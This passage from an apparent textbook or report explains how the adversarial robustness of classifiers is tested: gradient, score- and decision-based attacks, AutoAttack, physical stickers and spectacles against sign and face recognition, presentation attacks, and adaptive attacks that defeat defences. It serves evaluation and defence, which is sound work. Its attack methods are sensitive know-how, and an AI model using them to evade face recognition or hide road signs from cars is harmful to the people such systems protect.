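For the linear model described earlier, with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 0.6, a formula gives the smallest L∞ change that reaches the decision boundary at zero. Changing every input by 0.006 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 = 0.6, and no smaller change is enough. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network, so the attack has to search for a change that works.

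The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. It uses gradient descent to minimise the squared L2 size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty, which is positive as long as the correct class has the highest score. If c is too small, the attack may never cause a misclassification, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful change.

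FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) approximates the decision boundary near the current image as flat, moves to that flat boundary while staying close to the original image, and repeats these steps because the real boundary curves. The resulting image lies almost exactly on the real boundary. FAB is therefore unsuitable for models that add random noise to their calculations, because a slight variation can restore the correct answer.

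Minimum-distance attacks give robust accuracy for every budget at once. Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. At a budget of 0.025, the attack fails on three of the five images, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 0.05, it fails on only one, so robust accuracy is 20%. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve.

### Attacks that do not need the model's gradients

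Square Attack needs only the model's scores. It picks a random square region of the image, changes the pixels in it by the permitted amount, and submits the result to the model. It keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls relative to the others, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed on models where unreliable gradients cause PGD to fail.

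Brendel, Rauber and Bethge described an attack in 2018 for attackers who see only the model's decisions. It starts from an image that already gets the answer the attacker wants and moves it towards the original. Suppose the attacker wants the model to miss a fracture. They take an X-ray that the model labels "no fracture" and blend it equally with the fractured one. If the answer is still "no fracture", they add more of the fractured X-ray, and if not, they add less. Each test halves the range in which the answer could switch, so ten tests locate the switch to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then tries small random moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the fractured X-ray while the model still answers "no fracture".

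In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a substitute model and submits only the finished image to the target. Attackers can improve these attacks by adding momentum to PGD, which carries part of each step into the next to steady the direction. A transfer attack may fail because the substitute is poor rather than because the target is robust, so it is best to report its result separately.

### AutoAttack

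With so many attacks and settings, two testers can easily reach different results for the same model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as a common minimum test. It combines four attacks:

| Component | Access | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | Gradients | Any error within the budget | 100 steps |
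| Targeted APGD with DLR loss | Gradients | An error towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| Targeted FAB | Gradients | The smallest change towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| Square | Scores | Any error within the budget | 5,000 queries |

The nine classes are the wrong ones to which the model gives the highest scores on the original image.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 steps in a 100-step run. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving.

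The cross-entropy loss can also make PGD fail. As introduced earlier, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A classifier calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If the logits for three classes are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, p is about 0.87. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's answer, but it brings p so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

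The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another. For a correctly classified image, it is the negative of the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and logits of 500, 300 and 100 give the same value. On one model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to 41.16%.

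AutoAttack is called "parameter-free" because Croce and Hein fixed its settings once and used them on every dataset and model. The tester still chooses the distance and ε, but cannot accidentally or deliberately weaken the search with a bad step size. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and for all but one, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

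The standard version of AutoAttack does not suit every product. Its targeted DLR loss uses the third- and fourth-highest logits, but a fracture detector with two classes has only two logits. The tester would have to replace that component, for instance with APGD on the difference between the two logits, and the modified test would no longer be the standard one.

### Why one successful attack is enough

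Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack tried, so AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its four component attacks succeeds.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify 350 of those 900, and attack B makes it misclassify 300. Both totals include the same 200 images, so at least one attack succeeds on 350 + 300 − 200 = 450 images. The model classifies the other 900 − 450 = 450 correctly under both attacks.

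| Test | Images still right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% |
| A alone | 550 | 55% |
| B alone | 600 | 60% |
| A and B together | 450 | 45% |

Robust accuracy depends on the overlap between the attacks as well as the strength of each. It would remain 55% if B broke only images that A also breaks, and would fall to 25% if the two attacks broke no images in common.

The attack success rate for the same test can be 50% or 55%, depending on how it is calculated. The attacks made the model misclassify 450 of the 900 images that it had classified correctly, which is 50%. Some researchers instead subtract robust accuracy (45%) from 100%, which gives 55% because it includes the 100 images that the model got wrong without any attack.

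Real components can differ far more than A and B. One model that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB broke none of its images, so a tester who used only FAB would have called the model perfectly robust within the budget. The two APGD versions reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the best known result, which can come from another attack.

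### Text and tabular data

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as the brightness of a pixel can, so attacks on text replace, insert or delete characters or words, often up to a maximum number of edits. The tester can still use the gradient to find a replacement that is likely to raise the loss, as in HotFlip, an attack that Hummel and colleagues describe. The tester then has to try the replacement to see whether the model's answer changes.

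An attack on text must also preserve its meaning. If an attack on a CV-ranking model replaces "managed a team" with "led a team" and the CV's ranking jumps, the model has made an error. But replacing "assisted the manager" with "was the manager" changes the CV's claim, so a higher ranking may be correct. Software can compare the two sentences, but it relies on a language model that can be wrong, so careful tests also use human readers.

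For AdvGLUE, a benchmark published in 2021, Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks. They found that around 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled human readers too, and they removed these before testing models. Without this filter, the test would have counted many answers as errors when they were not clearly wrong. A fixed set of examples still cannot replace an attack on the product itself, because the examples were not designed to exploit that product's weaknesses.

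Hummel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text-message spam filter. They made a fixed sequence of edits to a few spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network", inserting spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. The filter caught every message they show. They call this a controlled check, not an attack, because they did not search for edits that would evade the filter. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a spammer who tries hundreds of variations.

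Tabular data, such as loan applications, have different constraints. An applicant cannot change their age, and the number of bank accounts must be a whole number. Other fields depend on each other. If an applicant earns €2,500 a month and pays €1,000 towards debts, the ratio of debt payments to income is 0.40. Plain PGD might lower the ratio to 0.30 without changing the other two fields, which produces an application that cannot exist. At the same income, a ratio of 0.30 would require payments of €750.

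The projection in PGD can enforce such rules. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the permitted region using both the attacker's budget and the constraints that make an example valid. For the loan application, the attack would restore the fixed fields, round values that must be whole numbers and recalculate the ratio after each step. It would then have to check the model's answer again, because these corrections may have undone the attack. Many credit models consist of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and provide no useful gradient. For these models, testers need a search based on scores or decisions.

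Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy published TabularBench, a benchmark for tabular data, in 2024. It covers five uses in finance, healthcare and security, including credit scoring, and more than 200 neural-network models. Its attack combines gradient steps with a search that stays within the constraints of each dataset. The benchmark is much closer to a high-risk credit system than a test on photographs is, but a provider would still have to write down the rules for its own application form.

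### Whether the tests can be trusted

A model can achieve high robust accuracy either because it is robust or because the attack was weak. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) connect this problem to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and warn that a certificate based on a flawed test may be invalid.

Their concern rests on *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. It tested them on nine image models, some with defences. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both those that compute an answer and those that compute a gradient. Without such a cap, an attack can look better merely because it makes more passes.

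One benchmark study recorded the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. It then scored each attack from 0% to 100% by how closely its robustness curve matched the curve for these smallest changes. No attack reached 100%, which supports using several attacks together. The targeted version of APGD came close for L∞ changes, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

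Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. For L1 changes, whose size is the sum of the changes to all pixels, the original APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. It would probably have done better with a higher limit on passes, so part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up.

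The original APGD code did not always perform best. On ImageNet with L∞ changes, it scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR loss. A provider who reports only that a product "passed APGD" therefore discloses very little about how strong the test was.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Testers notice a crash, so these errors are less dangerous than an unsuitable default setting, which lets the attack finish normally but makes the model look more robust than it is.

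AttackBench compares attacks one at a time. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) used a similar score to build combinations of minimum-distance attacks. Their program starts with an empty combination. At each step, it adds either a new attack or more passes for one already chosen, whichever brings the largest improvement per pass. They used 17 models to build combinations with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, then tested the combinations on 13 other models.

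At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest combination gave these results on the 13 new models:

| Distance | Models on which it matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the new method was better for L2 and slightly worse for L∞, the most common distance in this field. The new method was also given more computation, since AutoAttack needed at most about 7,000 passes per image on these models. But for L2, the combination with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-pass combination.

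Scionis and colleagues make a stronger case against testing at a single budget. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by AutoAttack's results, and 17 moved at least five places when the L2 budget varied. A defence that came first for L∞ changes ranked in the bottom half for the other three distances. A provider could therefore make a product look better than its rivals by choosing a favourable ε or distance, and a full robustness curve makes that choice harder to hide.

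The new combinations cannot replace AutoAttack, because they contain only gradient-based attacks and may fail against a defence that makes gradients useless, which is when Square is most valuable. The method can still save effort, because more computation can only lower a measured curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running more passes.

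The steps of an attack might also reveal something that its final result does not. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined this in August 2026 with three small networks that classified pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He tested them with 20-step PGD and three restarts:

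| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The second row shows the problem with reporting results at a single budget. A report that gave only the result at 0.1 would make the two adversarially trained models look almost equal.

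Durgule then recorded every step of the attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average final loss was 0.388 for one adversarially trained model and 0.440 for the other. He concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness, because the two models' curves were similar even though their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. But he recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two models had nearly the same robust accuracy, so one would expect similar losses.

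His measurements of gradient direction support the conclusion better. He calculated how closely the gradients at successive steps agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Near the start of the attack, the average was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The two models thus responded very differently during the attack, even though their robust accuracy at that budget was almost the same. The study covers one dataset and one small network design, so it is only a first indication.

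Durgule also reports that the loss stopped rising before the 20th step and takes this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That sign may be unreliable, because in Croce and Hein's experiments the loss often levelled off under PGD with a fixed step size, and APGD then reached a higher loss on the same models.

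## Attacks with physical objects and on face recognition

The attacks in the previous section change the image file directly. A person walking past a security camera can only change the scene in front of it, by wearing something, holding something up or putting a sticker on a wall. Precise changes are much harder to make this way, because the attacker doesn't control how the camera turns the scene into pixels. But the attacker is also no longer limited to small perturbations, since a sticker can be as bright as they like.

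### What happens between the object and the pixels

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties of making a classifier misread a road sign by putting a pattern on it. The distance and angle change constantly as a car approaches, the light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the sign or the lens. The attacker can alter only the sign, whereas digital attacks also alter the background. A printer can produce only some colours, and those imperfectly.

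Distance alone can erase a fine pattern. If two neighbouring dots have brightness 0.2 and 0.8, a camera far enough away records both as one pixel with a brightness of about 0.5. The camera may also adjust the exposure, sharpen the image and compress it before the model receives it.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured how much error printing and scanning add to an attack's changes. When the attack could alter every pixel of a face digitally, it succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, presumably on the usual 256-level scale. Printing and scanning such changes introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the average change the attack had made.

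It was reasonable to doubt that physical attacks would work. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some printed adversarial images still fooled a model, but Lu and colleagues argued a year later that such attacks would rarely survive realistic changes in viewpoint.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that objection with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker does not know which view the camera will have, so they look for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views. If x is the original pattern, they choose the altered pattern x′ that maximises

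E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of light or added camera noise, and E is the average over all of them. P is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class y*. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets.

The search resembles PGD, except that at each step the computer draws a new batch of random views and averages the gradients over them.

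Suppose pattern A gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side and in shade, while pattern B gives it 0.60 in all three views. An attack optimized only for the front view selects A. Expectation over transformation maximizes the average log probability across the views, which is about −3.07 for A and −0.51 for B, so it selects B. The model then misclassifies the object in all three views if 0.60 is the highest score.

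In simulation, Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 altered images and showed each to a classifier in 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.4% of them. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photos of each:

| Object | Attacker's chosen answer | Another wrong answer | Correct answer |
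|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to look like a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The simulation did not have to match reality exactly, but it had to include enough variation, including the printer's colour errors. A pattern that must work in a wider range of views generally needs a larger and more visible change. Researchers also use the same averaging to attack defences that add random noise.

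### Spectacles, stickers and patches

Sharif and colleagues had already used a simpler form of averaging in 2016. They printed patterned spectacle frames for about $0.22 a pair and optimised each pattern over many photos of the wearer while shifting and rotating the frames slightly. They also penalised colours the printer could not reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur.

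Three of the researchers wore the frames. In every test of avoiding recognition, the model failed to recognise the wearer in at least 80% of photos, although one wearer needed larger frames against one model. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. Four of six attempts succeeded in at least 87% of photos, and the other two in about 16%. When Sharif and colleagues accepted only answers above a confidence threshold, as an operator might, the success rates of the four stronger attempts fell to between 48% and 100%, and those of the other two fell to zero. The test conditions were also easy, with a fixed distance, neutral expressions and a room without outside windows.

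Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their model classified it as a speed limit sign in 100% of photos taken from fixed positions and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had built the model themselves and knew its parameters. The model received images already cropped to the sign, while a car first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that Lu and colleagues found the stickers did not fool detectors. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector.

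In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did not try to hide the attack. They optimised a colourful round sticker over many photos, positions, sizes and angles so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. One model identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed beside the banana. An attacker could share the sticker online as a file for others to print. However, the printed sticker had some effect on a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

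### Tests on commercial products

Most early demonstrations used models that the researchers had built or downloaded. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, by drawing spectacles onto digital photos. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. However, they had trained the service to distinguish only ten people, and they did not print the spectacles. The experiment shows that the service was vulnerable to digital attacks, but not that someone wearing the spectacles could have fooled it in person.

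*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs. Tests on single products cannot show how common the weakness is, so *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Such cars fall under type-approval law and not directly under Article 15, but the study shows how laboratory attacks can perform against finished products.

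Wang and colleagues tested "hiding" attacks, in which stickers on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign are meant to keep a car from recognising it. They reproduced the three published hiding attacks that had worked across different models in physical tests, and developed each on two public models. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives.

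| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues' group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations worked on all three drives and hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs.

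The attacks may have failed partly because the cars remember signs they have already detected. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

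When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to their own measurements on public models, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The true rate may be higher, because a sticker that works at 20 metres probably often works at 19 metres too.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. The attacks may have transferred badly from the public models to the cars' software, which Wang and colleagues could not inspect.

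The test also has limits that could make the cars look safer than they are. The speed limit in the rooftop car park was 5 mph, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take less than four seconds and have far fewer chances to detect and remember the sign. Three drives are also few. An attack that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues consider a different result unlikely, because each drive already gave the car many chances to detect the sign. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

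Wang and colleagues did not test "appearing" attacks on the cars, in which a poster makes a car detect a sign that is not there. These attacks are easier when a car remembers the signs it detects, because the false sign needs to be detected only once. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. On public models, Wang and colleagues estimated success rates of 12.4% for SIB's hiding attack and 64.2% for its appearing attack when the attacker did not know the model. Memory that protects a system against hiding attacks can therefore make it more vulnerable to appearing attacks, and a provider who tested only hiding attacks would miss this.

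### Masks, prints and replays

Most people who try to fool face recognition can hold up a photo of someone else, which doesn't require computing gradients. Laboratories test for this under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3. It defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device, such as a camera, with the aim of interfering with the system. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants the system to take them for someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid being recognised.

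The laboratory makes fake faces or fingerprints and presents them to the device repeatedly. The standard groups them into "species", each made by a common production method. It then defines two error rates for the part of the system that detects fakes:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks with one species that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine.
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly rejects as attacks.

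Suppose a laboratory presents three species 200 times each:

| Species | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 4 | 2% |
| Video replayed on a tablet | 10 | 5% |
| Silicone mask | 60 | 30% |

If the detector also rejects 25 of 1,000 genuine presentations, its BPCER is 2.5%. A stricter setting might stop more masks but turn away more genuine users. The standard requires a separate error rate for each species because a combined rate, here 12.3%, would hide that masks work almost one time in three.

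It gives the example of two systems. The first stops every attack from nine species but none from a tenth, so it stops 90% overall. The second stops 85% of attacks from each of the ten. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time.

To get in, a fake must pass the detector and also match the victim's face. If the detector accepted 60 of 200 masks and 40 of those matched, the whole system would let in 20% of mask attacks. ISO/IEC calls this percentage the impostor attack presentation accept rate.

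These numbers apply only to the fakes tested. ISO/IEC warns that a different material or a more skilled tester can produce a very different rate, and that another laboratory may not reproduce the result. For fingerprints, it estimates that existing materials could easily yield tens of thousands of kinds of fake. Testers often need the actual device, because many products use extra sensors that stored images cannot imitate.

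A mask imitates the victim, whereas an adversarial pattern exploits what the model has learned and need not look like anyone. Sharif and colleagues note that checks for a live face can stop many masks and photos. Someone wearing patterned spectacles has a live face, so they might pass such a check. The standard's definition of an attack is wide enough to include the spectacles, and a laboratory could treat them as another species. But a low APCER for spectacles designed against one model would be weak evidence about spectacles designed against another model or an updated version of the same one. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, instead combines pixel-level attacks with optimised accessories and varies what the attacker knows.

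Under the Act, attacks that hide a person's identity probably matter more than attacks that impersonate someone else, because Annex III covers police searches of recorded video, where a suspect wants to avoid being identified, but not identity checks such as face unlock. A test limited to impersonation would not address the risk that a suspect evades such a search.

### Whether laboratory results predict physical resilience

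The case for relying on robust accuracy is that a digital attacker can do everything a physical one can, and more, since any photo of a sticker is an array of pixels that somebody could have written directly. Sharif and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who cannot fool a system by editing the image will also struggle to fool it with an object. Digital tests are also faster. A laboratory can try thousands of images overnight, while Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to drive past each of 14 signs three times.

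This argument holds only if both attackers may make the same changes, but a patch can change pixels by far more than the usual limit of 8/255. The spectacles covered about 6.5% of the image but could turn a dark pixel bright. Brown and colleagues conclude that defending only against small changes is not enough. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand a patch.

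Low robust accuracy can also understate how well a product resists physical attacks. A model may fail against changes that no printer can reproduce, and the surrounding product may add protection, such as a confidence threshold or a car's memory. The results on the cars also did not follow the laboratory ranking. FTE, which had transferred best between models in the laboratory, never worked on the cars, while RP2, which had transferred worst, fooled a car on every drive. With only three attacks, this mismatch could be chance. It also concerns the strength of the attacks, not the robust accuracy of the cars' models, which nobody outside the manufacturers could measure.

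The sceptics have the better argument about the usual small-budget tests, but their argument does not rule out digital testing in general. A tester can simulate a patch of realistic size, place it in thousands of scenes under varied light and distance, and run the images through the whole product, including its memory and thresholds. The tester can then print the most successful patterns and film them with the product's own camera to check how accurate the simulation was. A provider can do this with full access to its own model. Wang and colleagues did not have such access, so their 6.67% is not a safe estimate of what a better-informed attacker could achieve.

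## Why defences fail against attackers who adapt to them

A provider whose model does badly in these tests can add a defence. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most defences for image models train the model on adversarial examples, add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or clean the input before it reaches the model. The paper also counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

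Many of these defences had done well in tests because the attacks were not tailored to them. Defences often do much worse against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### The argument

The case against relying on ordinary tests has three premises:

1. A claim that a model is robust within a budget covers every input the budget permits.
2. A test examines only some of those inputs, so it gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.
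3. A defence can make errors harder for a particular attack to find without making them rarer.

It follows that a high score against an attack not adapted to the defence is weak evidence of robustness.

A test can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a robustness claim covers. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image take 17 values, or fewer if the number is near either end of its range. That makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images, of which AutoAttack examines a few thousand. Such a small search can succeed only because something, usually the gradient, guides it towards errors. A defence that disrupts this guidance can do very well on the test while leaving the errors in place.

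### A defence that rounds its input

Suppose a model has a single input between 0 and 1 and reports a fracture when its score is above zero. Its designer rounds the input to the nearest 0.1, hoping to erase small changes:

score = 10 × (input rounded to 0.1) − 5.2

A healthy bone gives an input of 0.54. This rounds to 0.5, so the score is −0.2 and the model correctly reports no fracture. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.03 can raise it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of +0.8. The changed input is an adversarial example because the model now wrongly reports a fracture.

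A gradient attack that starts at 0.54 will miss the adversarial example because a tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0.5. The slope is therefore zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients are useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples remain. PGD's random start would land above 0.55 about one time in three here, but a random start is unlikely to work when thousands of pixels have to move in the right direction.

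*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which gets round this problem. The attack computes the score with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged, which gives the rounding step a slope of 1. The score then appears to rise by 10 for each unit of input, so the attack increases the input. One step of 0.02 takes the input to 0.56, where the real score is +0.8.

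The attack has to keep the rounding when it computes the score. Without rounding, the score at 0.54 would be +0.2, and the attacker would wrongly believe that the unaltered input already fooled the model. Athalye and his co-authors found that, on two real defences, using the approximation for both calculations was either useless or many times less effective.

In this example, the answer changes at 0.52 without rounding and at 0.55 with it. Rounding makes some inputs safer and others more exposed, but BPDA can still find the point where the answer changes.

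Designers have proposed much the same defence for photographs. One group tested five ways of transforming an image before classification, including rounding brightness to fewer levels. The best transformations kept accuracy above 60% under the group's own attacks. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and averaging over random variations to reduce the accuracy of the strongest transformation to 0% at the smallest budget the group had considered.

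### Randomness and long calculations

Some defences change each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in six runs out of ten and −4 in the other four. An attack that uses a single run will move that pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. The average gradient is +0.2, so an attack that averages over enough runs will move it the right way. This applies expectation over transformation, the method that made printed patterns work from many angles, to randomness inside the model.

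One such defence resized photographs to a random size and added a random border. Its designers attacked it with a small set of fixed sizes and borders, which reduced the model's accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors used an attack that averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

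Randomness can also introduce its own weakness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a randomised defence that misclassified even unaltered images in 5% to 10% of runs. At 10% per run, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 22 times has about a 90% chance of causing at least one error.

Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing in a long calculation. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by a fifth, only 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two ten-billionths, of it remains. PixelDefend, which Athalye and his co-authors also tested, cleans an image with a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like. The cleaning takes so many steps that PixelDefend's designers considered a direct attack impractical. They reported 46% robust accuracy, and an attack using BPDA reduced this to 9%.

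### Detectors

When a model has a detector, the attacker's altered image must fool the model and also look normal to the detector. Standard attacks often fail the second test because they leave traces. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so the model becomes unusually confident in the wrong answer. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change, so its images lie close to the decision boundary, and a little noise can restore the correct answer. A detector that checks for unusual confidence and for sensitivity to noise will catch both attacks.

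An attacker who knows how a detector works can avoid leaving the traces it looks for. Tramèr and his co-authors tested a detector that compares a model's logits, or raw scores, with and without added noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack took an ordinary photograph of another class and searched for an altered image with the same logits as that photograph.

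For example, a normal picture of a cat might have logits of 12 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". PGD might alter a picture of a dog so that its logits are 60 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", which looks suspicious. The adaptive attack would aim for 12 and 3 instead. In the real test, the detector caught 17% of the images made this way. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still wrongly flagged some normal images.

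Adding more detectors does not necessarily help. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017) reports attacks that defeated several combined defences with small changes to the input. It also reports that examples made to fool one detector often fooled others. Article 15(5) lists detection among its measures, but a detector's success rate against standard attacks does not show whether it would stop someone trying to get past it.

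### Attacks that pursue the wrong goal

An attacker's search can follow good gradients and still fail because its loss measures the wrong thing. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, a March 2026 preprint by Yu, Feng and colleagues, showed that this happened with a recent kind of defence that adds dummy classes.

A model with ten classes gets ten more, one paired with each real class. During training, the designers steer adversarial pictures of cats towards "dummy cat". In use, the system translates "dummy cat" back into "cat", so the final answer is still correct. AutoAttack tries to make some other class score higher than "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat":

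| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 5 | 3 | 1 | Cat |
| After a standard attack | 2 | 6 | 1 | Cat |
| After an attack on both cat classes | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dog |

These logits are invented, but the attack in the last row works like the one in the preprint. That attack lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together, concentrating on whichever is currently higher. On one CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 58.61% using 4,900 steps. The new attack reduced it to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a 1,000-step version reduced it to 29.52%.

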